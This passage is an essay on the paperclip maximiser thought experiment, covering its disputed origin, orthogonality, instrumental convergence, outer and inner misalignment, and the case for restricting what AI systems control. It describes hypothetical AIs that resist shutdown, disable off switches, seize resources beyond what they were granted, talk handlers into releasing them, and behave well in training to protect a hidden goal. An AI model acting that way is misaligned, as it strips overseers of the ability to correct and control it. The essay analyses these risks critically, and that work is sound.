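# The paperclip maximiser and the case for restricting what an AI controls

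## What the paperclip maximiser is, and the terms needed to discuss it

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined, highly capable AI whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. Philosophers and AI researchers use it as a thought experiment about the dangers of advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in a 2003 paper, and it is still in use. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (ABC News, 2026) mentioned it alongside engineered diseases and nuclear war. It also bears on the practical question of how much money, machinery and infrastructure people should let an AI control.

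In the story, somebody builds a very capable AI and gives it one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. It starts sensibly, by buying wire and running presses. Then it works out that it could make more paperclips with more steel, electricity and factories, so it sets about getting them. It also takes steps to stop people switching it off or changing its goal, because either would mean fewer paperclips. It does not stop at a million or a trillion, because one more paperclip always counts as an improvement. It uses farmland, power stations and water for production, and people die for lack of these, unless the AI has already killed them as a threat. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), the AI converts the whole Earth into paperclip factories and then moves on to space.

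No one in the paperclip maximiser story acts out of hatred. Bostrom thought that science fiction had taught people to expect a hostile organisation that programs software to conquer the world. According to Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, the danger he had in mind was a powerful and wholly nonhuman agent without common sense. The goal has to be dull, because if he had imagined an AI that wanted to win wars, readers would have blamed the war. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* says paperclips were chosen partly because they carry little emotional load and seem harmless.

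Another reason, according to the same entry, is that nobody is likely to build such a thing. The story was never a forecast about paperclips, so it is no objection that a stationery company would never do this. Bostrom called his 2003 paper a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas, but he did mean it to bear on real systems. In a 2014 interview with Kathleen Miles, published as *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he said that the analogy "extends to any AI". That much bigger claim needs a separate argument, because the story by itself can show only that an outcome is conceivable, not that it is likely.

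### Intelligence and goals

In most tellings, the AI is a superintelligence, which Bostrom defined in 2003 as an intellect far better than the best human minds at almost everything, including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. Corporations and the scientific community can do things that no single person could, but they do not qualify either, because they are not unified enough to count as one intellect, and nobody can hold a live conversation with the scientific community as a whole.

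The social skills in that definition matter here because an AI that can persuade people may get things nobody meant to give it. The definition covers what the system can work out and how well it can deal with people, but not what it owns or which machines it controls.

The story does not strictly require a superintelligence. The Alignment Forum entry describes a version in which people have automated so much of society that a far less capable AI can take over the rest by some fairly narrow trick. That takeover depends largely on connections that people have already made.

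An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or machines, such as booking a flight, rather than only producing text for a person to read, such as a list of flights to choose from. Philosophers use the word more loosely, for anything that pursues goals, including people. Bostrom contrasts a "mere tool" with an autonomous agent, by which he means a system that shows initiative and makes its own plans.

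A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal, such as getting money or staying switched on, is what it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. Someone saving for a holiday, for example, wants the money to pay for the holiday. The blog post *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) suggests identifying the final goal as the one to which the agent tailors everything else it does. Saying that a machine "wants" something means only that it picks the actions it predicts will bring that goal nearer, and does not imply that it feels anything.

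Maximising differs from reaching a set amount, though by less than one would hope. An agent with the goal of as many paperclips as possible never finishes. An agent with the goal of making 32 ought to finish at the thirty-second. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explains why it might not. Suppose the agent scores the world at 1 if 32 good paperclips exist and at 0 if they do not, and always takes the action with the highest expected score. The expected score is then simply the probability that the 32 paperclips exist and meet the specification:

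expected score = 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

After building them, the agent might put p at 99.99%. A recount would raise it to 99.999%. If the recount has no downside for the agent and no other action scores higher, it recounts. Then it recounts again, and gathers resources for better tests. When Miles suggested a limit of 100 paperclips a day for ten days, Bostrom gave her the same answer, that the AI might go on to build a counting apparatus the size of a planet.

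The weak point in this argument is its assumption that checking has no downside. *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an agent that has to make a batch of paperclips every year. If it seizes resources for another recount, people may resist, and their resistance is more likely to threaten next year's batch than a miscount that thousands of recounts have missed. On this argument, a goal with limits on both scale and time is safer. An instruction to bring a quart of milk "as soon as possible" has no time limit and could be riskier than it sounds. A simpler solution is for the agent to stop once it is 99% sure. It would then never start the endless recounting, which comes from the rule of always taking the highest-scoring action and has little to do with the number 32.

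The reporter who interviewed Bostrom for Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) asked, in effect, why a machine so much smarter than people would want something so stupid, and whether it would not simply understand what they had meant. Bostrom's reply is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. One of his examples is an AI whose final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a system could be very good at all of these while counting sand. It might understand that its makers had hoped for something else, but that would not give it a reason to stop.

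Bostrom allows for exceptions in extreme cases, such as a very simple system that may be unable to hold complicated goals. The thesis is also only about what is possible, not how likely anyone is to build a sand-counter, though Bostrom thinks simple goals like this would be easier to build in than humanlike values.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. For example, hardly anyone wants to file a tax return for its own sake, but a violinist and a property developer both file because the trouble from not filing would interfere with their other goals. Bostrom lists five such means for artificial agents: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. The paperclip maximiser would resist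 being switched off and seek steel because both help it make paperclips, even if it had no survival instinct or greed.

How strongly an agent would pursue these means depends on its situation. Bostrom concedes that an agent may not find resources worth gathering if they are hard to get or if it competes with others as powerful as itself. He also describes the reverse case, in which an AI that calculates digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as that yields the most digits, and turn on them as soon as it expects more digits without them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalised the idea using decision theory. He found some truth in it but perhaps not much predictive use, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals. He concluded that the prediction is better for agents with a good chance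 of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, what an AI is in a position to take affects how it is likely to behave, as well as how much damage it could do.

### A model and what people connect it to

People use "an AI" to mean both a model and the system built around it, but for present-day AI it helps to separate the two. A language model is a trained program that, on its own, only takes in text and returns text. The system is the model together with the software around it. That software may be a chat window, or a program that treats parts of the model's output as commands and carries them out, using whatever tools and passwords people have supplied.

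Suppose a firm asks a model which of its invoices are due. In a chat window, the model answers that invoice 118 is due, for £40,000, and an accountant reads the answer and decides what to do. If the firm has instead given the system its bank credentials and a program that executes payment instructions, the model produces much the same line of text and £40,000 leaves the account. If invoice 118 is a forgery, the accountant has a chance to notice in the first arrangement, but nobody does in the second unless the firm has built in a check. The model is identical in both, so judging whether a model is safe often requires knowing what it is connected to.

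The developer is the organisation that trains a model. The deployer is the person or organisation that connects a model to tools, data or machines and sets it to work. In the invoice example, the developer is an AI company and the deployer is the firm, or in practice the employee who set up the model. One company can be both, as when an AI company runs its own agents on its own servers.

Consequential resources are money, machinery, infrastructure, weapons or credentials whose misuse would do serious harm. The password to a payroll account is one because of the access it gives, while a read-only copy of a product catalogue is not. The edge of the category is blurry. For example, an email account can be used to reset the passwords to many other accounts, even though it looks minor.

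Granted access is what people have connected a system to and permitted it to do. Acquired access is reach or influence that a system gains without anyone deciding to give it. The machine in Chen's version of the paperclip story starts with granted access, buying paperclips with money that somebody has let it spend. Later it steals paperclips without anyone's approval, which is acquired access.

Nuclear weapons are a less fanciful example. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards in the command and control systems. According to ABC News, they saw two ways this might change. People might grant AI models access by integrating them into the "decision chain", or the models might acquire access to the systems without authorisation.

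Real cases can mix granted and acquired access. Suppose a deployer gives an agent an email account, and the agent uses it to talk a member of staff into sharing a database password. The deployer granted the email account, but the agent acquired access to the database. The classification is less clear when a deployer hands over an administrator's login for one small job without realising that it also covers payroll. Nobody consciously decided to hand over payroll, but it still makes more sense to call this granted access, because the deployer provided the login and could have found out what it covered.

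Even a chat window gives an AI some connection to the outside world, since there is a person at the other end. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer and able to communicate only by text might persuade its handlers to release it.

### Two claims to examine

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, thinks the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power. His September 2026 article in Information Age, *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, ranks the story as the second least likely of five doomsday scenarios. He points out that turning the planet into paperclip factories would require planning permission, and that even with permission there would be lawsuits, a public outcry and activists in front of the bulldozers. This is a good objection if the AI has only the access people granted it and has to go through the usual channels. It is weaker if the AI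 can acquire more access, because it could then bypass those channels.

This discussion involves two claims. The first is that a harmless goal can lead to catastrophe, and the second is that people reduce the risk when they withhold control of consequential resources from AI systems. A person can hold either claim without the other. A bank manager who thinks the paperclip story is nonsense still has reason to keep an error-prone AI away from the payment system, while someone who finds the story convincing may think that a superintelligence would get round any restriction.

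## Where the example came from and how it has been retold

Bostrom usually gets the credit for the paperclip maximiser, but the earliest confirmed public mention is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On 11 March 2003 he posted a message about hostile AI to Extropians, a mailing list for topics such as cryonics, nanotechnology, AI and politics. He wrote that the kind he had in mind had none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence", which it devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. He added that this seems stupid to people only because they judge it with their whole moral make-up. He mentioned the paperclips in passing and did not present them as a new idea.

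Bostrom presented his paper at InterSymp 2003, a conference on systems research and cybernetics in Baden-Baden, Germany, from 28 July to 2 August 2003. The Internet Archive's 29 July copy of his homepage does not list the paper, but its 5 August copy does, so he probably put it online during the conference or just after. That was four to five months after Yudkowsky's post.

In February 2018, Yudkowsky said on the podcast of the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris that, as far as he knew, the idea was his (transcript: *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, MIRI, 2018). He said that people had searched the archive of the mailing list where it plausibly began, and that if it did begin there, he was the first to write "paperclips". In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an even earlier message in which he remembered describing an AI whose goal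 is best met by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. There is no public sign that anyone has found it.

Editors of the wiki on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, have twice changed the credit for the example. The older text, LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, credits Bostrom. The edit history of LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* shows that an editor changed the credit to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky "circa 2003", and that a later edit changed it to Yudkowsky's message to the mailing list.

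The dates do not show who thought of the example first, because academics send papers to conference organisers months before they present them. Bostrom may have written his in the spring of 2003 or even in late 2002, so it could have come before or after Yudkowsky's post. He may have read the post, since both men belonged to the list, but he might equally have mentioned paperclips to Yudkowsky first. His paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works but credits nobody for the paperclips, which could mean that he invented the example or only that he thought it too small to need credit. The two men could also easily have thought of it independently, since anyone at a desk trying to think of a dull manufactured object has a fair chance of picking a paperclip.

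The search for an earlier mention is also incomplete. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reports about 130,000 messages over roughly eight years in the older archive alone. Someone used an AI model to search that archive and the archive of SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky founded. The model found no mention of paperclips before March 2003, and it dated the first discussion of them on SL4 to June 2004. But Yudkowsky had already used "making lots of paperclips" as a passing example on SL4 in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (2004), which is filed under February. If the search missed that message, it could have missed others. A search for the word "paperclips" would also miss anyone who had made the same point with a different object.

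The reasoning behind the example predates the paperclips. In December 1998 Yudkowsky argued by email that if something is objectively the moral thing to do, people can rely on superintelligent machines to follow the same reasoning. Yudkowsky (1998) quotes Bostrom's reply that he was "not at all certain" that superintelligence implied morality, since some very intelligent people are also very wicked. The following March another correspondent, Billy Brown, wrote that he could not see a superintelligence caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom's reply, in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), begins "Why not?" Bostrom was therefore leaning towards both the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence about four years before the first known paperclip example, while Yudkowsky at that time disagreed with him about orthogonality.

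Yudkowsky made the earliest confirmed mention of the example and Bostrom wrote the earliest paper containing it, but nobody has shown that either took it from the other. The question of origin matters mainly because Yudkowsky has since said that most people learned the wrong lesson from the example.

### The two passages in Bostrom's paper

Bostrom mentions paperclips twice in the 2003 paper, for different purposes. The first mention is in a list of ways a superintelligence would differ from other technology. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence need not resent serving people. It could have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish at all to "liberate" itself. It could also have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. Bostrom uses paperclips here to show how wide the range of possible goals is,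 not to illustrate the result of someone's mistake.

The second mention comes later, where Bostrom discusses whether people should speed up or delay the development of superintelligence. He considers how its makers might fail to give it good values. They might deliberately build it to serve only themselves, or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might make a big mistake in designing its goal system. As an example of what such a mistake could cause, he describes paperclip factories spreading over the Earth and into space. He thinks a subtler mistake could produce a world that people today would call desirable but that had permanently lost something essential to a good life. He concludes that people should be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, because they might get it.

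Bostrom does not explain what the programmers' mistake was. They might have written down a bad goal, or written down a good one and built a machine that ended up with a different goal. His warning about wishes fits the first explanation better, and most later writers have told the story that way.

The example also fits the kind of machine Bostrom had in mind. He recommended building a superintelligence with an explicit top goal, arguing that such a machine would have a reason to keep that goal, so a friendly one would stay friendly. But programmers who write down a goal can write down the wrong one. Developers of today's language models instead adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and none of those numbers is a statement of what the model is for.

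Neither passage mentions anything people have let the AI control. Bostrom expected power to follow from ability. He thought a superintelligence would plan better than anyone else and invent technologies nobody else had, so it would quite possibly have no rival. He also thought even an isolated one might get out. His safeguard was therefore to choose the right goal, and he did not propose limiting what the machine could reach. He ends the paper by recommending that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect them from other dangers, such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology.

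### Squiggles, and two ways to end up with the wrong goal

In December 2018 Yudkowsky explained on Twitter what he had originally meant. He had imagined a superintelligence whose goal "seems randomly-rolled" from a human point of view, and which happens to get the most value per gram from tiny molecular structures that resemble paperclips. Nobody in this version asks for paperclips. The makers try to give the AI some other goal, but it ends up with one they did not choose and may not know about. Yudkowsky later preferred the word "squiggles", which avoids confusion with real paperclips, and editors at the Alignment Forum renamed their wiki entry to match.

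The squiggles are tiny because, if every object of the right shape counts for one point, a maximiser scores more by making each object as small as it can be and still count. A gram of iron, which contains roughly 10²² atoms, is enough for about one ordinary paperclip. If 10,000 atoms are enough to make the shape, the same gram makes about 10¹⁸ of them, or a billion billion. The danger does not depend on the size, since an AI that covered the Earth in giant clocks for no one to look at would be just as bad.

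One argument for expecting a goal like this is that more intelligent systems find more compact ways of representing things, and that the most compact goals apply everywhere and add up a score over many small, separate items. An example is "as many of these as possible", as opposed to "run a good hospital". As a system became more intelligent, its goals might therefore shrink towards squiggles. Rewarding better behaviour in training might not prevent this, because a system that knew it was in training might behave well for the time being to protect the goal it had. The argument is speculative throughout, and its weakest step is probably the one from knowledge to goals, since physicists who find a more compact way to describe the world don't want fewer things as a result.

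The usual version of the story illustrates what researchers now call outer misalignment, in which the goal that people specify or reward is not the one they want the system to pursue. The squiggle version illustrates inner misalignment, in which training leaves the system with a goal other than the one its developers were training it towards.

Suppose a warehouse is training a robot to deliver urgent parcels first. If the managers reward it for the number of parcels it carries to the door, it may learn to carry the same light parcel back and forth. This is outer misalignment, because the robot is doing what earns the reward, but the managers chose the wrong reward. Now suppose they reward it only for delivering urgent parcels, but every urgent parcel in training happens to have a red label. The robot may learn to go for anything red. This is inner misalignment, and nobody notices it until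 parcels that aren't urgent are also red, for example when many come in Christmas wrapping.

The managers can fix the first robot by changing the reward. That would not help with the second, because its reward was already correct. They would have to train it on more varied parcels or find some way of checking what it had learned. The distinction between the two cases is not always this clear. In training, the red parcels and the urgent parcels were the same, so someone could argue that the managers had in effect been rewarding the second robot for picking up red parcels, and that its reward was also at fault.

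The distinction also affects how easily people can decide what to keep from an AI. Anyone who reads the instruction "make as many paperclips as possible" can guess that the system will need steel, and can limit how much it may order. If nobody knows the system's goal, its deployer can restrict only the things that would be useful for almost any goal, such as money and computing power.

When the wiki's editors changed the name, some readers objected that the change treated two ideas as one. The ideas share an origin, but a paperclip maximiser, as most people understand it, is not an example of a squiggle maximiser. One reader thought the paperclip story was a good way to introduce newcomers to the subject, while the squiggle version was a theory about what an AI would do after it had killed everybody. The same reader had seen no argument for expecting molecular squiggles in particular.

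The objection is sound, because people in the usual version get what they asked for and regret it, while in the squiggle version they never get it at all. Both kinds of failure can produce tiny, worthless objects. The Alignment Forum entry includes a 2008 example, also Yudkowsky's, in which an AI has the goal of increasing the number of smiles, as a stand-in for human happiness, and fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. This is outer misalignment, because the fault lies in the stand-in that somebody chose.

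In October 2022 Yudkowsky was still complaining that people misunderstood the example, and he called the lesson they took from it "false and not valuable". He has a point, because a reader who knows only the usual version may conclude that careful wording is enough, when it does nothing about inner misalignment. But "not valuable" is too harsh, because people do set bad targets, and an AI that faithfully pursues one can do a lot of damage.

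His account of what he first meant is hard to check. The post of March 2003 mentions neither molecules nor training and does not explain how the AI came by its goal, so it is compatible with either reading. Until someone finds the earlier message, his memory is the only evidence for his account. An editor at LessWrong seems to have had the same thought, since the entry used to state as fact that inner misalignment was the original lesson and now reads that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this.

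### What the AI controls in later versions

Later writers gave the story a setting, which lets readers ask what the AI controls at the start and who gave it that control. Bostrom moved the AI into a factory in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The computer scientist Stuart Russell used a robot that fetches coffee, most fully in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is the AI, and the science fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross each compared such machines with corporations. The most recent version in the table is Toby Walsh's, published in Information Age in September 2026.

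| Version | What the AI controls at the start | Who gave it that |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's paper (2003) | Not stated | Not stated |
| LessWrong Wiki | Not stated, though it can earn money | Not stated |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | Production in a factory | The factory's owners |
| *Universal Paperclips* (2017) | A small paperclip business and a little computing power | Its human supervisors |
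| Chiang and Stross (2017) | A company's money, staff and property | Investors and the law |
| Russell's coffee robot (2019) | Its own body, and perhaps its off switch | Its owner |
| Walsh (2026) | Not stated, but it needs planning permission to build | Not stated |

Short retellings tend to be vague about how the scenario begins. A typical one is *Let's make paperclips!*, on the website of Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. Arun imagines people giving a capable AI the sole objective of making paperclips, after which it might eventually transform "everything it can reach". The damage depends entirely on how far the AI can reach, which Arun does not discuss. He is more interested in arguing that a world committed to making paperclips would be surprisingly rich.

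The older entry on the LessWrong Wiki has a little more detail. An AI of roughly human intelligence might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start to manufacture them, and would then repeatedly improve its own intelligence. Each step depends on something outside the AI. It needs a customer and an account to receive payment if it is to earn money, and access to its own code and probably to more computers if it is to improve itself. Somebody has to supply these things or fail to stop the AI from taking them, but the entry mentions no such person.

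In *Superintelligence*, somebody designs an AI to manage production in a factory and gives it the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The result is the same as in the 2003 paper. This is clearly outer misalignment, since the owners specify the goal themselves. Bostrom also considers limited targets, such as exactly one million paperclips, or any number from 999,000 to 1,001,000. He thinks these could fail too, because the AI could recount its paperclips endlessly, as with the target of 32.

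Control of a factory accounts for only the first part of the disaster. An AI that can only set the speed of the presses can wreck them, and if it can also order wire, it can bankrupt the owner. To do much more, it needs credit, land, or people who will do as it asks, and no factory owner can give it control of the Earth. Bostrom accounts for the rest with a separate assumption. According to a 2014 summary of the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he is discussing an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage" over all other intelligences, meaning a lead so large that nobody can stop it. With that much power, even a minor error in its goal could become a catastrophe. He calls failures of this kind malignant and expects plenty of benign ones as well.

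A reader can therefore accept what happens inside the factory but doubt what happens outside it. A spending limit on wire would do a lot to contain a clumsy AI manager, but much less to contain one that already had a decisive advantage over everybody, which is the kind the book is mainly about.

In Russell's much smaller-scale version, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee works out that it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, has made the same point in nearly the same words on Harris's podcast, *Making Sense*.

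The owner gives this robot a body and lets it move freely around the building because it needs both to fetch coffee. Whether it also controls its off switch depends on where the switch is. If the switch is a button on its chest, the robot can cover it. If the switch is in a locked room down the corridor, the robot has the same reason to interfere with it but much less opportunity.

Russell's own remedy is to change the goal. He would build a robot that tries to do what its owner wants but is unsure what that is, so that it learns something when the owner reaches for the switch. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the coffee is worth 10 points to the owner, and a 40% chance that it is worth minus 20, perhaps because the owner has a heart condition. Suppose also that the owner knows which is true and will stop the robot if the coffee would do harm. Being switched off scores 0. Then:

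disabling the switch and fetching the coffee = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

leaving the switch alone = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone. If it were certain that the coffee was worth 10, it would gain nothing by letting the owner stop it, and it would lose something if the owner might press the switch by mistake. So the remedy works only while the robot is unsure and the owner is a reasonably good judge. The remedy also depends on training actually giving the robot the goal of doing what its owner wants. Training may fail to do this, a problem called inner misalignment.

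The game *Universal Paperclips* begins with a button that makes one paperclip. The player sells the paperclips, sets the price, buys wire and soon buys machines that make paperclips automatically. As production grows, the AI's human supervisors give it points of Trust, and the player spends each point on another processor or more memory. The player can earn extra Trust by curing cancer or male baldness, or by giving the supervisors money. The game also includes a program for trading stocks. With 100 points of Trust, the player can release a fleet of "hypnodrones", after which people no longer obstruct the AI. *Ai paperclips thought experiment game frank lantz* (2017), a press piece from the week of the game's release, advises readers to play at least until they get the drones. It calls turning all the matter in the universe into paperclips a logical ending, but adds that there is more to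 do after that.

Lantz's game shows the handover of control in more detail than any of the other versions. The supervisors repeatedly give a bit more computing power to a system that has done well so far. No single increase looks reckless, and nobody decides to give the AI the world, but it uses what they granted to acquire everything else. The supervisors also rely on poor evidence. A cure for cancer shows that the system is capable and useful, but an AI that wanted only paperclips would hand over the same cure if doing so got it another processor.

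None of this is evidence about how real supervisors would behave. Lantz designed the game so that players could finish it, and his supervisors add Trust automatically, without asking why a paperclip business needs so much memory. Real supervisors might ask, though they would find it harder if each increase had made the company money.

Ted Chiang compared the paperclip maximiser to a technology company in an essay for BuzzFeed News in December 2017. He started from a similar story, in which an AI that picks strawberries ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. He thought technology companies already behaved this way, pursuing growth whatever damage it did, and that the people who ran them were imagining superintelligence in their own image. Charles Stross argued in a lecture the same month that corporations are in effect slow AIs. He compared revenue to the paperclips in the story,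 because a company has to bring in revenue whatever it sells.

A company starts with far more than Bostrom's AI does. Investors give it money, and the law lets it own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. It is also a much weaker maximiser, because at almost every step it needs people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign. If an AI ran the same business through software, fewer people could do any of that.

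The comparison is still useful, because people have long experience of restricting what companies may control. A bank needs a licence before it can take deposits, and a regulator can stop two large firms from merging. Such rules prevent a good deal of harm without anyone having to find out a company's "real" goals. But companies also lobby to change the rules, sometimes successfully, so they can end up with powers that nobody meant to give them.

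Companies also face the obstacles in Walsh's 2026 retelling, from planning permission to protesters, and fairly often get past them with good lawyers or a promise of jobs. Walsh does not mention that software cannot own land or sign a planning application, though this would seem to help his case. A person or a company would have to do it on the AI's behalf. But if a paperclip company had set the AI to work, and the first factory was making money, the company might be happy to apply for the second.

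## The argument from a harmless goal to catastrophe, premise by premise

The paperclip story combines several claims that a reader can doubt one at a time. Written out, the argument from a harmless goal to catastrophe needs five premises:

1. A very capable AI can have an arbitrary final goal, such as making paperclips.
2. It pursues that goal without limit.
3. More resources and less interference from people would help it reach the goal.
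4. It can get those resources.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

All five premises have to be true of the same system. An AI with a foolish goal is only a nuisance if it has no way to get steel, and an AI that could take all the steel in the world is hardly a nuisance if it wants one box of paperclips. The premises also don't explain why anybody would build such a system. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's longer argument about real AI begins with the claims that powerful agents will become affordable and that people will have strong incentives to build them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out his argument in order to criticise it.

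### Knowing what people meant, and wanting it

The first premise is the orthogonality thesis, and the usual objection is that such a clever system would know what people had meant. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that any program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals humans gave it would also understand the problems it was causing them. Russell's 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* accepts that the machine may well understand, but denies that this would stop it. If the best plan for reaching a goal hurts people, the goal must have left out something they value, and the machine has no reason to care about what its goal leaves out. A self-driving car doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. Similarly, a con artist knows exactly what his victim wants and uses that knowledge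 to deceive him.

Russell's reply addresses Brooks's version, which concerns only understanding. It is weaker against the view that the training that gives an AI its understanding could also give it a decent goal. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised this possibility in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Nobody can write down precise rules for recognising a face or flying a helicopter, yet engineers have trained systems to do both. Human preferences are also hard to write down, but that alone does not show that a system can't learn them.

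Thorstad takes this further with an example from Russell, who imagined a superintelligent AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everybody on Earth tumours so that it can run millions of trials at once. Thorstad finds this easy to believe of a machine whose programmers have to hard-code its goal as a short instruction, but much harder to believe of a system that has learned from human writing on nearly every subject, including medical ethics. He put the tumour plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it on moral grounds. That is fairly weak evidence, since a system that rejects a plan in conversation might still follow a similar one when carrying out a task.

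He also asks how wrong an AI's goal must be to cause a catastrophe. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has an unintended goal, but almost nobody would mind. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or care so much about something else that it outweighs this concern. He thinks examples of training gone wrong fall far short of that. In one, an agent that was supposed to open chests learned to collect the keys instead. That agent was much simpler than a language model, which can explain what is wrong with hoarding keys.

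Some people hope that an AI with a bad goal would correct it as it became more intelligent. One suggestion is to trick the AI into believing that it already wants a wonderful future, so that it rebuilds itself to match. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that turning a completely alien goal into one compatible with human flourishing may be about as hard as building a well-behaved AI from scratch. An AI able to change its goal that much would probably also notice the trick.

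The premise is hard to deny if it is only that a capable AI *can* have an arbitrary goal. But a catastrophe requires someone to build such an AI, and Russell's reply to Brooks gives no reason to expect that anyone will.

### A target of a million paperclips

The second premise seems easy to avoid by asking for a fixed number. The standard reply is Bostrom's argument about endless recounting, but the gains from recounting are very small. Suppose an AI scores 1 if a million paperclips exist and is 99.9% sure that they do. Another round of checking would raise that to 99.99%:

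gain from checking = 0.9999 − 0.999 = 0.0009

If checking is free, even a gain this small is enough to keep the AI counting.

The AI behaves differently if its goal puts a price on resources. Suppose it loses 0.0001 for every kilowatt-hour of electricity it uses, and a round of checking takes five:

first check = 0.0009 − 0.0005 = 0.0004

second check = 0.00009 − 0.0005 = −0.00041

The AI checks once and stops. A second check would raise its confidence only from 99.99% to 99.999%, a tenth of the gain from the first check, while using just as much electricity. Any fixed penalty per check would eventually end the checking, because the gains keep shrinking.

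It is hard to penalise the AI for using every resource it might use. If the penalty covers only the factory's own electricity, the AI has a reason to do its counting with electricity from the bakery next door. A complete list of penalties would have to cover everything people want to protect, and if programmers could write that list, there would have been little problem to begin with. An incomplete list would still help a lot, because an AI penalised for using energy, land, metal and computing time would be unlikely to build a counting apparatus the size of a planet.

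A fixed target also limits how much risk is worth taking. Once the AI is 99.9% sure it has met the target, further checking can add at most 0.001 to its expected score. It would therefore turn down any plan with more than about a one in a thousand chance of getting the paperclips destroyed, and fighting humanity presumably carries a bigger risk than that. But a modest target gives people little protection from an AI that is almost certain to win, such as the overwhelmingly powerful one Bostrom had in mind.

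An open-ended maximiser has no such ceiling. Suppose it also cares about people, and considers their losing control of the world as bad as losing a trillion paperclips. A trillion one-gram paperclips need only a million tonnes of steel, a small fraction of what the world produces in a year. If taking over would let the AI make two trillion more, it takes over. Thorstad calls this kind of failure "rapid swamping".

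Limits can apply to an agent's methods as well as to its target. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith imagines a sect of people who love paperclips. They are kind and scrupulously law-abiding. They spend all their spare money on paperclips, and the rich ones own warehouses full of them. He can't see why a liberal society would object to them. They want as many paperclips as they can get by decent means, but they don't melt down their neighbours' cars, because their neighbours' wishes matter to them regardless of the effect on the paperclip supply.

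Yudkowsky answers that such niceness is specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that AIs would not have it by default. Carlsmith replies "maybe so", because he is mainly interested in what human niceness consists of. Whether Yudkowsky is right depends on what training does, which the paperclip thought experiment can't settle.

This premise depends on the example more than the others do, because a paperclip maximiser has an unlimited goal by definition. A useful AI does not need such a goal, since no sensible customer wants as many paperclips as possible regardless of the consequences. Anyone who applies the argument to a real system therefore has to show that the system would behave like a maximiser even though nobody asked for one.

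### Why resources would help almost any agent

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has often objected that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell's coffee robot is an answer to this objection, because it protects itself only to fetch the coffee. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008, and Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012. Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, had a mathematical version of the paperclip story, in which an AI that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, turns the planet into computers to work on it.

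Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove part of this argument. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states (situations), a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function gives every state a score. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward.

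Their measure of power is roughly how well an agent could do from where it stands, averaged over many goals it might have. For example, let every state have a random score between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states, and stay in the better one, gets the higher of two random scores, which averages 2/3. With five states to choose from it would average 5/6. The general definition is:

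power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

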